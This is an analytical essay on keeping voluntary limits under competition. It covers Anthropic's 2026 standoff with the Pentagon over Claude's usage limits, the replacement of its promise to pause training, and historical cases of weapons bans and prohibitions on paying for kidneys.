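Anthropic also had no means of enforcing the limits. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so the Pentagon could have broken the agreement without Anthropic finding out. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

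The defence department nevertheless wanted the limits removed, and in autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

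Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act instead, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it, and refused on 26 February.

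The Pentagon had a serious argument about democracy, which was that voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but have no control over a software company's terms of service. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, also said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call for permission if it needed an exception. An officer under attack could hardly wait for a supplier to answer. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military operations beyond the two limits. Anthropic's refusal also could do little to stop the Pentagon if, as Hegseth said, other suppliers were willing to do the work.

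### The punishment and the replacement

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred all companies that do business with the armed forces from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Under his order, a company catering at a naval base could not have used Anthropic's Claude to do its accounts.

The contract Anthropic stood to lose was worth at most $200 million over two years. In court, the company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be twenty times the contract's annual value. Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about staying associated with the company. One partner had already switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

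OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It said the agreement also excluded domestic mass surveillance and prevented its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The second promise adds little, because American policy does not require a human to approve each attack. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's stated safeguards "safety theater".

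In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic to its rivals. This included Maven, the programme Google had left eight years earlier. Michael said that its users preferred the latest ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had an interest in praising the replacements, but the speed of the change suggests that Anthropic, though it held to its refusal, could not have kept the armed forces from using AI as they wished.

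The refusal won some support at OpenAI and Google, where employees filed a brief backing Anthropic in one of its lawsuits, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees can sometimes change a company's policy, as they did at Google in 2018, but this time OpenAI kept its contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the government had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In March the California judge suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled them illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also saw no good evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models, since the Pentagon tests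 each one before using it. The government weakened its own claim on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, when Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here".

The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the danger, ruling two to one on 25 September that the Pentagon could keep its designation under the other law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse some national security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

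Even the Californian judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. A company that sets limits can therefore always lose the contract, and the courts are deciding only how much further the government may go. Their decision matters a great deal to the next company in this position, which may be willing to lose one customer over a principle but could be ruined by losing every customer that also sells to the government.

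### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic voluntarily gave up another of its limits. Since 2023 it had promised stronger safeguards as its models became capable of more dangerous things, such as helping someone make biological weapons. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

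The promise had an exception that many people overlooked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace it to a footnote that at first covered only an "extreme emergency". From the second version of the policy, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to reach the same level of capability, so the commitment was weakest in a close race with such a rival.

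No customer or government publicly pressed Anthropic to drop the promise. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, blamed competition, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds had not led others to act. The American government had come to favour competitiveness over safety. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services.

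Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it at least matches them |
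| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close race in which some rivals lack strong safety measures | No commitment to delay |

The last situation seems the most likely, and it is also the one in which a pause would have the biggest downsides. Anthropic no longer promises to pause, though it clarified in April that it may still choose to (Anthropic, 2026). It has kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

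Anthropic never had to find out how much keeping the promise would set it back. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, but it admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic is right that a single company can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. If a company with a two-month lead pauses for six months, a rival reaches the same point two months later than the company would have, and the company ends up four months behind.

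But the pause would not necessarily make the world less safe. Suppose four developers each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 7.8%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, it falls to 5.9%. Stopping would increase the total risk only if it raised the risk from each remaining developer above about 2.7%. That could happen if they took less care without a cautious rival to match, or if they lost the benefit of its safety research. Anthropic's case therefore depends on how much it improves its rivals' behaviour, which is very hard to measure.

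Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, thought a pause would also have been a credible signal to others that the danger was real, and might have led to collective action. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break.

Other critics felt deceived. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. There is a real danger that other companies will reason the same way, because eleven others had adopted similar policies by Williams and Freund's count.

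Critics repeated the complaint in November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. They evidently agreed that Anthropic was inconsistent, but not on what it should do instead. Anthropic's argument about competition explains why a company might build something it considers dangerous, but every company in the race could use it as an excuse.

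### From lone limits to common rules

If competition makes it too hard for one company to keep limits alone, the remedy is to apply them to every competitor. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's own logic implied that it should have been pressing harder for regulation. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a similar case to the American government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked it to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research.

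In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call. Their support requires nothing of their companies until a law takes effect, but it is what one would expect if each company wanted to go more slowly and was afraid to do so alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require the leading developers to assess the risks of their models, submit the models to outside testing and admit independent evaluators to their offices. The law would also let the government block dangerous training. A company that developed a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

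These proposals would correct the main weakness of Anthropic's old promise, because a company could no longer excuse itself by pointing to a domestic rival. But someone would still have to decide when a model was "much stronger", and Anthropic had found its own thresholds hard to apply even without a competitor disputing the result.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the industry was shaping regulation to suit itself. The charge has some basis. If testing and evaluation cost $30 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.3% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 30%. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but a company that helps write the law can also influence which developers qualify as small.

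The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would apply to the companies with the strongest models and give those behind them time to catch up. A rule that benefits a company can also be good for everyone else, just as a ban on untested chatbots may benefit therapists as well as the public. A rule is better judged by whether it would restrain its sponsors as much as their rivals, which depends on details such as who appoints the evaluators and who can overrule them.

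A law also needs a government that wants to enforce it. In the dispute over Claude, the American government itself demanded that a company abandon its limits, and punished it for refusing. The power to block dangerous training could protect the public, but officials could also use it against a developer that had annoyed them. An independent regulator and a right of appeal would reduce that risk.

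American law would not bind developers in China either. If Chinese developers were six months behind, two 90-day waits would use up the American lead unless China imposed similar delays. Without an international agreement, the United States would face the same choice Anthropic did, and would have the same reason to give up its limits.

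## Submarines, poison gas and landmines: weapons limits under military rivalry

States have often agreed to limit a weapon and later fought an enemy that could gain by using it. Morrow, in *Order within Anarchy*, calls the twentieth-century record of treaties on wartime conduct mixed. Germany and Britain entered the Second World War having promised to restrict submarine attacks and not to use poison gas first. They dropped the limits on submarines within months, yet neither attacked the other with gas in almost six years of fighting. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, points out that both outcomes occurred in the same war, so a difference in what was at stake cannot explain why one limit held and the other failed.

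### The submarine rule

The main naval powers agreed in 1930, and reaffirmed in the London Protocol of 1936, that a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first getting the people on board to safety. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and near land or another ship. Obeying the rule was dangerous because the submarine had to surface and search the ship, which exposed it to aircraft and warships. The submarine also had no room for the ship's crew.

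Germany eventually had much to gain by ignoring the protocol, since Britain imported much of its food and nearly all its oil by sea. German submarines sank roughly 2,800 merchant ships during the war. In September 1939, however, Germany had only 26 ocean-going submarines, and about a third could normally be on patrol. Their commander, Karl Dönitz, thought he needed 300. Hitler also hoped to make peace with Britain and keep the United States out of the war, so he ordered his captains to obey the rules. German submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War in 1917.

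On 3 September, the day Britain declared war, a German captain named Lemp torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* north-west of Ireland and killed 112 people. He said he had mistaken her for an armed cruiser, although the evening was clear and he was close enough to see that she had no guns. Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which violated the spirit of the protocol. German submariners used these measures to argue for attacking merchant ships freely. By October they were largely doing so, and British submarines began doing the same in the spring of 1940.

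### How the ban on gas held

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas, though many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Few governments trusted it, and Britain issued about 38 million gas masks to its civilians before the Second World War. Gas also had military value. British planners thought it might break the enemy's lines if the Allied advance stalled in Italy or France. Germany produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than any chemical weapon the Allies had.

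Several incidents could have started a gas war. In 1939 Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge in Jaslo, killing some German soldiers. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and a senior general stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, German bombers hit an American ship that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. About 1,000 civilians died in the raid and its aftermath, many of them from the gas, and the Allies tried to hide the cause. At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied chemical store and sent a cloud towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his opponent it was an accident, and his opponent believed him.

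Churchill came closest to breaking the ban deliberately. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were landing on London, he asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany, but they advised against it. Even as Germany collapsed in 1945, its army used scarce transport to move chemical weapons out of the Allies' path, partly so that an accident would not give the Allies an excuse to use their own.

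### Fear of retaliation

The simplest explanation is that each side feared a reply in kind. This fits the submarine war fairly well, because the British surface fleet had cleared much of Germany's trade from the seas and British submarines had few German merchant ships left to sink in return. Both sides had a lot to lose from gas. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that the Allies would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on Soviet troops. Hitler's experts reportedly warned him that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. They were wrong, but the warning may have helped to restrain him. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China, both against armies that could not reply in kind.

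But fear of retaliation did not protect cities from bombing. Britain and Germany had agreed at the start of the war not to bomb undefended civilians, and each could hit the other's towns. On 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. The next day Churchill ordered a raid on Berlin by about 100 bombers, and a chain of reprisals ended the restraint. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of gas should have been a stronger restraint than fear of firebombing, which was also horribly destructive.

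They also cite the Pacific war, where gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. They argue that the United States had no retaliation to fear there. Nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island of Iwo Jima in early 1945, so using gas might have saved many American lives. But Japan had gas and was using it in China, so retaliation was possible. Until Germany surrendered in May, an American gas attack might also have led to gas warfare in Europe. Still, given the lives at stake, fear of retaliation alone seems a weak explanation for American restraint.

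### What the armed services believed

Legro argues that whether weapons limits hold depends heavily on military culture, a service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. Officers plan for the weapons that fit these beliefs, seek funding for them and promote people who understand them. When an enemy breaks a limit by accident, officers who want to use the weapon treat the violation as a reason to retaliate, while those who don't treat it as a mistake.

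Dönitz had trained his crews to attack trade aggressively, and many had to learn the protocol's procedures from instructions issued on the eve of war. The British navy favoured battleships and saw submarines as weapons for weaker powers. A week after the *Athenia* was sunk, a British submarine sank another British submarine, the first serious mistake by the navy's submarines. In December 1939 a British captain with the German liner *Bremen* in range surfaced and ordered her to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft forced him to leave. He said afterwards that his orders stressed obedience to international law, but Lemp's orders had been equally strict.

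The same explanation applies to bombing. British air commanders had believed since the 1920s that they could win wars by bombing the enemy's industry and morale, while the German air force mainly prepared to support the army. When British bombers attacked German towns in May 1940, Germany did not retaliate. Neither country's army liked gas, which clogged supply lines and slowed the fast advances that German generals wanted. British officers also resented the civilian chemists who came with it. In 1944 the British chiefs of staff did not want gas to replace explosive and incendiary bombs, which they thought were effective.

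Legro finds that military culture correctly predicts the outcome of all seven episodes he compares, while the more familiar theory that armed forces always favour escalation correctly predicts only three. This evidence is limited because he already knew how each service had behaved when he described its culture, and because all seven episodes involve the same two countries. Most of the episodes also began with accidents, so they tell us less about whether leaders would break a limit on purpose.

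According to Legro, until the late 1930s the British navy mainly expected to fight Japan, an island dependent on trade, but did not seriously consider using submarines to blockade it. He offers this as evidence that the navy's beliefs did not simply reflect geography, even though Britain was also an island that lived by trade and had little reason to encourage attacks on merchant ships.

The American navy is a bigger problem for his theory. Legro says that it neglected the submarine before the war, much as the British navy did. Yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost. Germany's generals had also been sceptical of gas in the First World War, but they tried it in 1915, hoping to break the stalemate in the trenches. A service's dislike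 of a weapon may therefore disappear once the weapon seems likely to win the war.

### The moral taboo

Richard Price, a Canadian political scientist, gives more weight to a moral taboo that made gas unacceptable whatever its military value. He and Tannenwald trace the taboo to an almost accidental beginning. At The Hague in 1899, states banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, mostly because no such shells existed and the promise seemed unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding. They frightened the public so much that governments banned gas again and defended the new ban as merely restating the old one.

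In Price's account, the taboo had most of its effect long before any leader had to decide whether to use gas. Law and public disgust kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon with its own troops, training and career officers, so armies were poorly prepared to use it when war came. This explanation is hard to separate from Legro's, because the taboo may have helped create the military cultures that rejected gas. American troops in the Pacific burned Japanese soldiers alive with flamethrowers but did not use gas, and morality also seems the best explanation of that restraint. Roosevelt publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first.

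A taboo cannot explain why the submarine rule failed, since people condemned attacks on merchant ships as inhumane, just as they condemned gas. The taboo on gas also did not protect the Ethiopians or the Chinese. Price and Tannenwald respond that the ban grew out of a European idea of how "civilised" nations should fight one another, and the agreement of 1899 bound its members only in wars among themselves. Italy claimed that the Ethiopians had shown themselves unworthy of such treatment. But these victims also could not retaliate with gas, so the cases fit an explanation based on fear of retaliation just as well. Disgust at gas cannot explain German restraint on the battlefield either, because the same regime murdered more than two million people with gas in its death camps and vans.

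Fear of retaliation and doubts about the usefulness of gas probably did most to keep it off Europe's battlefields. The taboo strengthened those restraints by setting gas apart from weapons that were just as cruel. It also provided an unusually clear limit, because any use of gas would break the ban. Limits on submarine warfare were harder to apply, since a captain had to judge through a periscope, sometimes at night, whether a ship was armed. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that the simplicity of "no gas" made it easier to agree on than a limit on how much gas to use, or where.

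The ban on poison gas might still have failed if a country's survival had depended on breaking it. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on the beaches if the Germans landed, but Germany never invaded.

### Gas after 1945

Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s. Iraq used it repeatedly against Iran in the 1980s, and in 1988 used it to kill several thousand Kurds in the town of Halabja. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it said it supported the general ban and was only defending its territory. Foreign governments imposed little punishment.

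In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Price (2013) argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides in Syria denied responsibility and international outrage had pushed the government to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty, signed in 1993, bans possession as well as use. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined. War on the Rocks, an American security website, observes that states have often broken the ban over the past century with few international repercussions. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied.

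Denials show that using gas still harms a government's reputation, but a government that expects no other penalty may accept that harm. Most of the victims since 1945 have been rebels, civilians or armies with little ability to retaliate with gas, which again suggests that fear of retaliation matters. Yet Price and Tannenwald list wars, including Korea and Vietnam, in which the stronger side held back even though its enemy could not retaliate. The United States did use tear gas in Vietnam, but not the lethal gases in its stockpile. The ban has also become harder to break at short notice, because the convention's 193 members have destroyed all the stocks they declared.

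### The landmine treaty

Armies use anti-personnel mines to slow attacking soldiers and protect positions they cannot watch. The mines also kill farmers and children long after a war ends. In the mid-1990s, governments tried to restrict them under the UN convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, but decisions required consensus, and the resulting limits were modest. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing states to write a complete ban outside the UN system within fourteen months. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines under any circumstances.

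Under the treaty, 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but for years the main countries outside the treaty largely avoided using the mines.

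Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined the landmine ban only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. For some years this seemed to do Finland little harm, but in 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines on a huge scale. Ukraine's foreign ministry says this gave the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage".

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later. They said that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed their security. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), considers political changes in Finland and the United States and Finland's population and economy, but concludes that Finland decided to leave mainly because the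 war in Ukraine had changed its view of Russian tactics. Finland's military chief had pointed out in 2024 that Russia was attacking with large numbers of infantry, the troops that anti-personnel mines are designed to stop.

The Baltic states' withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes them as the largest exit from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. More than 160 members remain. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million and expects to sign contracts by late 2027. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Finland wants to make the mines at home. Zaghloul sees a tension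 between the purchase and Finland's campaign for international control of AI.

Supporters of leaving the treaty argue that a small army may need mines to delay a much larger one, and that a defender can map the mines it lays on its own land and remove them later. Opponents reply that mines mostly harm civilians, and that each departure makes the weapon more acceptable elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left behind by war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The European withdrawals cannot have caused this increase, which ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes mainly to Myanmar's civil war and Syria. Norway, a NATO member that also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty, so the Russian threat did not make withdrawal inevitable.

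The treaty's withdrawal rules gave threatened states a reason to leave while still at peace. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, but if the state is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. This rule was supposed to stop members from abandoning the ban when they most wanted to. If a government gave notice in January and an enemy invaded in May, the government would be bound throughout the war, whereas it could have used mines if it had given notice the previous summer.

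Ukraine was still in the treaty when Russia attacked, and in 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty for the rest of the war. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaign against mines, calls this unlawful. At a UN press conference on the report (UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025)), a speaker explained that the treaty applies in wartime and allows no exemptions, while the five other countries could lawfully leave because they were not at war. The treaty's supporters could not offer Ukraine another way to offset Russia's advantage.

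### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had put them into wide use. The weapons were close to becoming practical. A Chinese state company had advertised a portable laser that could damage eyes two or three kilometres away, and the American army had been developing lasers that could do the same. The Pentagon cancelled one of its main laser programmes in the month of the ban. More than 100 states have since joined the ban, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely.

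The ban on blinding lasers was probably never very hard to keep. It allows lasers that temporarily dazzle people or disable cameras and sensors, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. In battle, dazzling an enemy for a minute may be almost as useful as blinding him permanently, and soldiers can still use rifles. The ban did stop weapons that companies were ready to sell, so it may have prevented many injuries. But its survival is weak evidence that a similar ban would hold for a weapon that offered a decisive advantage.

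The 1899 ban on gas shells shows why such a record can mislead. The ban looked secure for 15 years because nobody had the weapon. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which let it argue that it had not broken a rule about shells, and both sides soon fired gas shells as well. The ban was still useful, because diplomats built the stronger ban of 1925 on it.

### Surviving an enemy's advantage

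A limit is much easier to keep when other weapons can serve most of the same purposes. Britain could bomb German cities without gas, and armies can fight without blinding people permanently. But Germany had no good substitute for submarines for cutting off Britain's imports. Finland left the landmine treaty when it no longer believed that other weapons could replace its mines.

A ban on a valuable weapon holds only if the side tempted to use it also has something to lose. Germany had good reason to expect that if it used gas, its own troops and cities would be gassed in return. Finland's promise not to use mines gave no similar reason for restraint to Russia, which had never joined the treaty and was already using them. Moral condemnation may deter a government that cares about its reputation, as it seems to have deterred the main countries outside the mine treaty for years, but it is a weak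 defence against an enemy that has already decided to accept the blame.

A weapons limit is easier to keep when it is clear, because neither side has to guess whether the other has broken it. It is also easier to keep when no armed service has built its plans and careers around the weapon, though the American navy showed how fast that can change once the equipment is ready. Destroying the equipment slows any reversal. Finland, for example, does not expect production of its new landmines to begin until 2028, three years after it decided to leave the treaty banning them.

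## Kidneys and blood plasma: bans on payment under shortage

In countries that forbid payment for kidneys, some patients die waiting for a transplant, and others spend years on dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood. The pressure to allow payment comes from these patients and from the cost of treating them. No foreign rival gains from the ban, whereas a country that gives up a useful weapon risks losing a war.

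A healthy person can live with one kidney, and so could sell the other. In 1983 a Virginia doctor, Barry Jacobs, announced plans to broker kidney sales between patients and sellers, including poor people from abroad. Congress responded with the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984, which made it a crime to transfer a human organ for "valuable consideration". Donors may still recover expenses such as travel. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, describe payment as illegal in every country except Iran.

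### What the American ban costs

According to the American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure* (2026), 97,059 Americans were waiting for a kidney on 3 April 2026. Surgeons had performed 28,378 kidney transplants in 2025, 6,521 of them from living donors. Official figures show that in 2024, 3,743 adults on the list died and another 4,901 left it because they had become too sick for a transplant, a total of about 24 people a day (Lentine, Smith and colleagues, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*). Britain also forbids payment, and its list grew from 4,743 people in March 2022 to 6,813 four years later, according to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026).

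The highest estimates of the ban's cost come from economists and doctors who want to end it. McCormick, Held and colleagues calculate in *Projecting the Economic Impact of Compensating Living Kidney Donors* that transplants could save about 62,000 of the Americans diagnosed with kidney failure each year from dialysis and early death, but present donations are enough for only 15,000. To save the other 47,000, they think the government would have to pay each living donor about $77,000, plus or minus 50%. An earlier estimate by much the same group, cited in Hild and Schmidhäuser's *Inequality as a Constraint on (Repugnant) Markets* (2026), put the cost of the ban at $46 billion a year, most of it the value of longer and healthier lives. The saving to taxpayers was about $12 billion, compared with the $52 billion a year they now spend on kidney failure, according to the Federation of American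 Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026).

These estimates assume that a great many people would sell a kidney. Each patient would need an average of one and a half kidneys over a lifetime, so 47,000 more patients a year would require about 70,500 more donors, almost eleven times as many as gave a kidney in 2025. No country has recruited living donors on close to that scale. But payment would still save about 4,700 people a year if it attracted only a tenth of those donors, so the case for it doesn't depend on ending the shortage.

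The shortage also has causes other than the ban. Lentine and colleagues report that 29.3% of the kidneys removed from dead donors in 2024 were never transplanted. If most of the 15,937 donors gave two, that is roughly 9,000 kidneys, though many came from old or sick donors. Public trust affects supply too. The Independent reports that transplants fell by 116 in 2025, and one analysis traced the drop to stories of surgical teams preparing to take organs from patients who still showed signs of life.

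The American ban on paying for kidneys has lasted more than forty years, despite great harm to patients who need one. But the legislators and voters who keep the ban rarely need a kidney themselves, which weakens the evidence that they keep it on principle.

### Iran's legal market

Iran has allowed payment for kidneys since 1988. A patients' association introduces the patient to a seller. The government pays the seller a fixed sum and provides temporary health insurance, and the patient pays an additional amount that the two negotiate. Foreigners may not buy kidneys from Iranians.

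Iranian doctors reported that this system had ended the waiting list by 1999. Critics replied that many poor patients had never reached the list. Roth cites two supporters of the system who believe it has also reduced the pressure on relatives to donate. But many sellers seem to have regretted selling. In 2001 the urologist Javaad Zargooshi reported that 85% of 300 sellers interviewed said they would not sell again.

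### Buying a kidney abroad

Bans elsewhere lead some patients to buy organs abroad. Yosuke Shimazono, writing in the World Health Organization's journal in 2007, conservatively estimated that 5% of the people who received organs in 2005 had bought them overseas. Foreigners may have received two thirds of the roughly 2,000 kidneys transplanted in Pakistan that year. Pakistan outlawed the trade in 2007.

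People who sell a kidney illegally earn little from it. Madhav Goyal and colleagues interviewed 305 people in the Indian city of Chennai who had sold a kidney, on average six years earlier. They had received an average of $1,070. Almost all had sold to pay off debts, but three quarters were still in debt. Their families' incomes had fallen by a third since the operation, and 79% would advise others against selling. India had banned the trade in 1994, but the police seldom acted against the brokers.

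Some sales also take place in countries with strict bans. In 2011 Levy Izhak Rosenbaum became the first person convicted of brokering organs under the American Act. He admitted arranging three transplants in American hospitals for a total of $410,000. Brokers like him coach sellers to pose as friends or relatives of the patient, so hospitals may not notice the sale.

A country can limit this relocation by acting against its own buyers. Until 2008, Israeli health insurers often paid for transplants abroad without asking where the organ came from. A law passed that year barred them from paying for transplants that involved organ trading. The number of Israelis who went abroad for a kidney fell from 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011. The same law encouraged donation at home, which may explain part of the fall.

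### How a kidney exchange works

Suppose Maria, who has blood type A, needs a kidney. Her husband Tom would give her one, but he has type B, so her immune system would attack it. In another city Joan, who has type B, has the same problem with her willing brother Paul, who has type A. Tom could give a kidney to Joan, and Paul could give one to Maria.

Both hospitals examine their donors and enter the medical details of each pair in a shared database. Software searches it for combinations that would allow the most transplants. A laboratory then mixes blood samples from each patient and the proposed donor to check for antibodies that blood typing does not detect. If the tests go well, surgeons operate on all four people at about the same time, so that Joan gets Tom's kidney and Maria gets Paul's. The timing matters because no court would make Paul give up a kidney if he changed his mind after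 his sister had received hers.

A chain avoids this problem. It begins with someone who offers a kidney to a stranger and wants nothing back. That donor gives to Maria, Tom then gives to Joan, and Paul gives to the next patient. Every pair receives a kidney before giving one, so the operations can be weeks or months apart. If Paul backs out, the next patient doesn't get his kidney but still has a donor to offer in another exchange.

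According to Lentine and colleagues, kidney exchanges accounted for 23.4% of American kidney transplants from living donors in 2024, or about 1,500. Exchanges cannot end the shortage, because most people on the waiting list have no willing donor.

### Why swaps were acceptable

The National Organ Transplant Act bans giving organs for "valuable consideration", and a lawyer could argue that in a kidney exchange each kidney is consideration for the other. In 2007 Congress amended the Act to permit such exchanges, with little opposition. Roth, who helped design the American exchanges, writes that a few early swaps had already shown that they did not provoke the repugnance that payment does. He observes that many things people approve of as gifts or swaps become repugnant to them when money is involved.

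The absence of money is not the whole explanation, because Boston rejected a trade in school priorities that involved no money. Equality between the parties probably also matters. Tom and Paul give up the same thing, face the same risk and act for the same reason, and neither does so out of poverty.

Hild and Schmidhäuser tested the effect of inequality on 1,073 people in the United States and nine European countries. Participants read about a kidney sale in which the buyer and seller both earned about $101,000, both earned about $33,000, or the buyer earned the larger sum and the seller the smaller. Compared with a sale between two well-off people, the wish to prevent the sale was 9.5 percentage points (27%) higher when a richer buyer faced a poorer seller, and only modestly higher when both were poor. When buyer and seller had equal incomes, people objected slightly more to a price of $150,000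 than to one of $15,000, perhaps because a large sum is hard to refuse, but when the buyer was richer, they objected much more to the lower price.

This helps explain why one type of swap did cause a dispute. In 2015 the American surgeon Michael Rees brought a married couple from the Philippines into an American chain. The wife could have given her husband a kidney directly, but they could not afford the surgery. Americans donated the money for it, and her kidney went to an American. Rees argued that everyone gained, and that the savings on dialysis in rich countries could pay for many more such operations. Opponents of organ sales replied that the scheme exploited the poor. The couple received no money for the kidney, but, unlike in ordinary swaps, the exchange was not between equals.

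### How much extra supply would change people's minds

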